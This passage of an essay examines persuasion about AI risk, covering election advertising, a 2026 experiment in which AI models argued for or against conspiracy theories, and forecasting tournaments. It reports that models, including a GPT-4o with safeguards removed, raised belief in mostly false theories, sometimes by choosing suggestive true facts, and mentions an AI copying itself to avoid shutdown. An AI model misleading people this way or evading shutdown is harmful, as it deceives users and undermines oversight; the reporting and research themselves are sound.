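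Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would have paid for the message only if their own tests had shown that it worked. Their spending is some evidence that it works, but the tests are private, and campaign professionals did barely better than chance when researchers asked them to predict which messages persuade. A fair test would show an advertisement about AI in randomly chosen areas and an equally expensive one about something else in the others, then compare the votes.

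Legislators may still act on their own reading of the election. A representative who thinks a colleague lost his seat because of AI money has a reason to vote for regulation, even if he would have lost without it. The kind of regulation she supports may depend on which message she thinks swayed voters. Most of the advertisements were about living costs, corruption and data centres, so they give her a clearer reason to restrict data centres than to require safety tests for AI systems that do not yet exist.

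## Do persuasive methods make beliefs more accurate?

A campaign advertisement can win votes whether or not it is true, and most methods that persuade people in experiments can also work for false claims. Nobody can yet check who is right about a slow, hard-to-test risk, and if a method would spread a false alarm just as well as a true one, the public can't judge from its success whether to be alarmed.

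### Methods that favour the truth

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguished symmetric from asymmetric weapons in a 2017 essay, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons". Symmetric weapons, among which he includes violence, rhetoric and storytelling, work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Logical debate is asymmetric, because the side that is right can usually produce better evidence. In the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, Alexander says this holds when everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which he admits may never happen.

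He later worried that the asymmetry could favour the wrong side. His follow-up, read aloud in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), considers traditions that work for reasons nobody can state, and so lose every debate. A similar problem could favour either side in debates about AI risk. Sceptics can point to years of uneventful use, which are easy to document, but worried people have spent more time writing down their arguments, so a newcomer may hear more of those.

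Whether facts are an asymmetric weapon is something researchers can test, by having the same persuader argue for true and false conclusions.

### The same AI on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the 2024 study in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories. In the new study, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The figures show the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

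| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, their arguments against the conspiracy theory were not consistently more persuasive than their arguments for it. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for it as stronger and more informative, which suggests that how informative people find an argument is a poor guide to its accuracy.

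False claims don't seem to have been necessary to raise belief in the theories the models promoted. Gemini made false claims 89% of the time and Claude 41%, yet Claude raised belief more. With GPT-4o, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context.

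The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of those conversations and often argued against it instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. By my calculation, that is 7.6 points, so weaker arguments account for a little over half of the drop, and the model's failure to argue as instructed accounts for the rest.

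 Those figures are rough, because the model probably balked most at the least plausible theories.

Among conversations in which the model would have argued either way, the truthful side was ahead by only 3 points, and the interval nearly included zero. Requiring accuracy therefore favours the truth, but only modestly if the persuader is still willing to mislead. A model's refusal to mislead has a larger effect. When told to promote the theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against them in most conversations and lowered belief in them by 14 points.

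Two other results are encouraging. In the first experiment, when a second AI conversation immediately corrected the false claims, people's belief in the theory ended up 5.8 points lower than it had been at the start. People were also more careful in public than in private. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it, and that rise could be due to chance.

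An accuracy rule would do less for arguments about AI catastrophe, because their central claim is a prediction that nobody can look up. The rule would cover only the supporting facts, and a persuader could choose true facts that alarm people, such as a list of incidents, or reassure them, such as a count of uneventful days. Pressing an AI to supply more facts can also make its claims less accurate, as happened in the British experiments.

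### Why detailed stories seem likely

Another problem with stories is that adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable but can make it more convincing. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding five details, each with a 90% chance of being true if everything before it is, lowers the probability to about 19%, although the longer version may well seem more lifelike.

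Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. They had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and the average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, even though the second event is a special case of the first. People make the error much less often when they think in counts, such as how many of 100 people fit each description.

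How easily people can imagine a risk also affects how likely they think it is. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students imagined catching an invented disease. This made them think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. By analogy, a story might make a robot uprising seem more likely, while trying to picture a gradual loss of control could make it seem less likely than before.

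In 2007, Yudkowsky warned against treating fiction as evidence. A novelist picks the ending that suits the plot, so the ending is not evidence of how often such things happen, yet people argue about AI as if *The Terminator* had really happened. Even those who reject the film's scenario may start from it and adjust. The warning also applies to the fictional scenario in his 2025 book with Soares, which can illustrate their argument but not support it.

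The best argument for describing risks in detail is that people neglect real possibilities until someone spells them out. In a 1994 paper, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but when others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. But listing accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately raised the total for unnatural deaths from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%. Detail raised both estimates, so it improved accuracy only when the original estimate was too low.

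A scenario could therefore make beliefs more accurate in someone who has never considered an AI catastrophe, but less accurate in someone who already overestimates the risk. Writers would help readers by telling them that the story almost certainly won't happen as written, but that many different stories could end the same way. For example, twenty separate routes to disaster with a 0.5% chance each would add up to 10%.

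### Months of argument

If exchanging arguments moves people towards the truth, their views should converge when they do it for long enough. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people exchanged arguments from June to October 2022. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the right answers, so they paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting other participants' answers.

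The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. They differed most on AI, and few people changed their minds. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since decades would pass before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

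Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format, describing rivalry between teams, slow comment threads and notes that took effort to read. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 ruled out some of these explanations. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

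| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

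Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried participants). But the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. This distrust is a sensible guard against the conjunction fallacy, but it would also lead them to dismiss a sound argument that happened to be long.

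The sceptics would have been moved by a demonstration, such as an outside evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's 2026 breach is closer to such a demonstration than any argument is, but it doesn't fully meet that standard. Even learning the answer to the best question that could be settled by 2030 would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

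Experts in other fields have a somewhat better record of changing their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% called it complicated. But those scholars could usually run an experiment together. On AI catastrophe, the two groups made few predictions that differed, so even a fair debate could offer little evidence to change anyone's mind.

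Field found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are also the least concerned. This doesn't settle the question either, because learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

### Who was nearer on AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* includes four about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, experts had given the actual results on these four questions a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

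In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that the same pattern continued into 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

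*AI 2027* forecast the speed of AI progress well, although the conjunction fallacy gives reason to distrust such detailed scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, and they later revised this to about 75%. They were grading their own forecast, but Todd's range of 70% to 90% is similar. A scenario can be right about the trend, which is the part readers can check, even if the events in its plot never happen.

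Careful arguments can also lead to wrong conclusions. A 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power available with the amount a brain might need, and estimated that AI would match humans in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the report's premises were impressively correct but its date was about twenty years too late.

People who expected fast AI progress, many of whom also worry about catastrophe, predicted its speed more accurately. This is a reason to give their forecasts of speed more weight, but it does not settle how likely catastrophe is. Across all 38 tournament questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to people's views on existential risk.

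The follow-up study shows why expecting faster AI progress would not be enough to raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe much. They already gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13% (0.12 / 0.9). Faster progress could raise it further by leaving less time to prepare, but most of the disagreement was about what goals such systems would have, whether they could kill everyone and how well society would respond.

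Skill at forecasting may not carry over to questions about slow, hard-to-test risks. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to express a risk. If one side of a die has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. Giving both numbers shows people how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which sides have stars.

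### When the date passes

A warning with a date is easy to check, which is good for accuracy but puts the forecaster's reputation at risk. If she correctly estimates a 10% chance of disaster by 2030, there is a 90% chance that no disaster will happen by then and she will look wrong.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The areas may have differed in other ways, but the finding is consistent with the idea that people stop heeding warnings after false alarms.

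A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests that giving people probabilities can help when warnings sometimes prove false. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes raised false alarms. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. Adding the probability of frost improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. However, they saw the outcome every night, so they could learn what a 30% chance meant, which people can't do with existential risk.

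Some prominent claims about AI have already missed their dates. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, four of them as failures, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and these were about capability rather than catastrophe. Some may also be only a little late, since Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The public may not make such allowances. *AI 2027* has a date in its title, but at the pace its authors measured in February 2026, the takeoff to superintelligence it describes would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Someone who remembers only the title could call it a false alarm before then.

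### Including the other side

Campaigners can protect themselves partly by admitting doubts and objections from the start. In a two-sided message, the speaker presents opposing arguments as well as her own. In a 1999 meta-analysis, O'Keefe found that such messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the opposing arguments (r of about .08), and slightly less persuasive if they only mentioned them (about −.05). This fits the AI Impacts poll, in which unanswered counterarguments seemed to make people less worried.

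Addressing opposing arguments may help more later, when people hear the other side, than it does at first. In a 1949 experiment, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played high school students a radio talk arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. One version gave only the arguments for this, and the other also dealt with arguments against it. Both were about equally persuasive at first. A week later, some students heard a talk for the opposite view. Among those students, the net share who had moved towards the original message was 2% for the one-sided version and 61% for the two-sided one.

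That is a large effect on belief about a danger that nobody in the room could check, but the example should also make campaigners cautious. The two-sided talk had made students hold more firmly to a reassuring forecast, and the Soviet Union then tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials had expected. A speaker can choose weak objections that are easy to answer. Two-sided messages are more likely to make beliefs accurate if critics supply the objections and the speaker says which ones she cannot answer.
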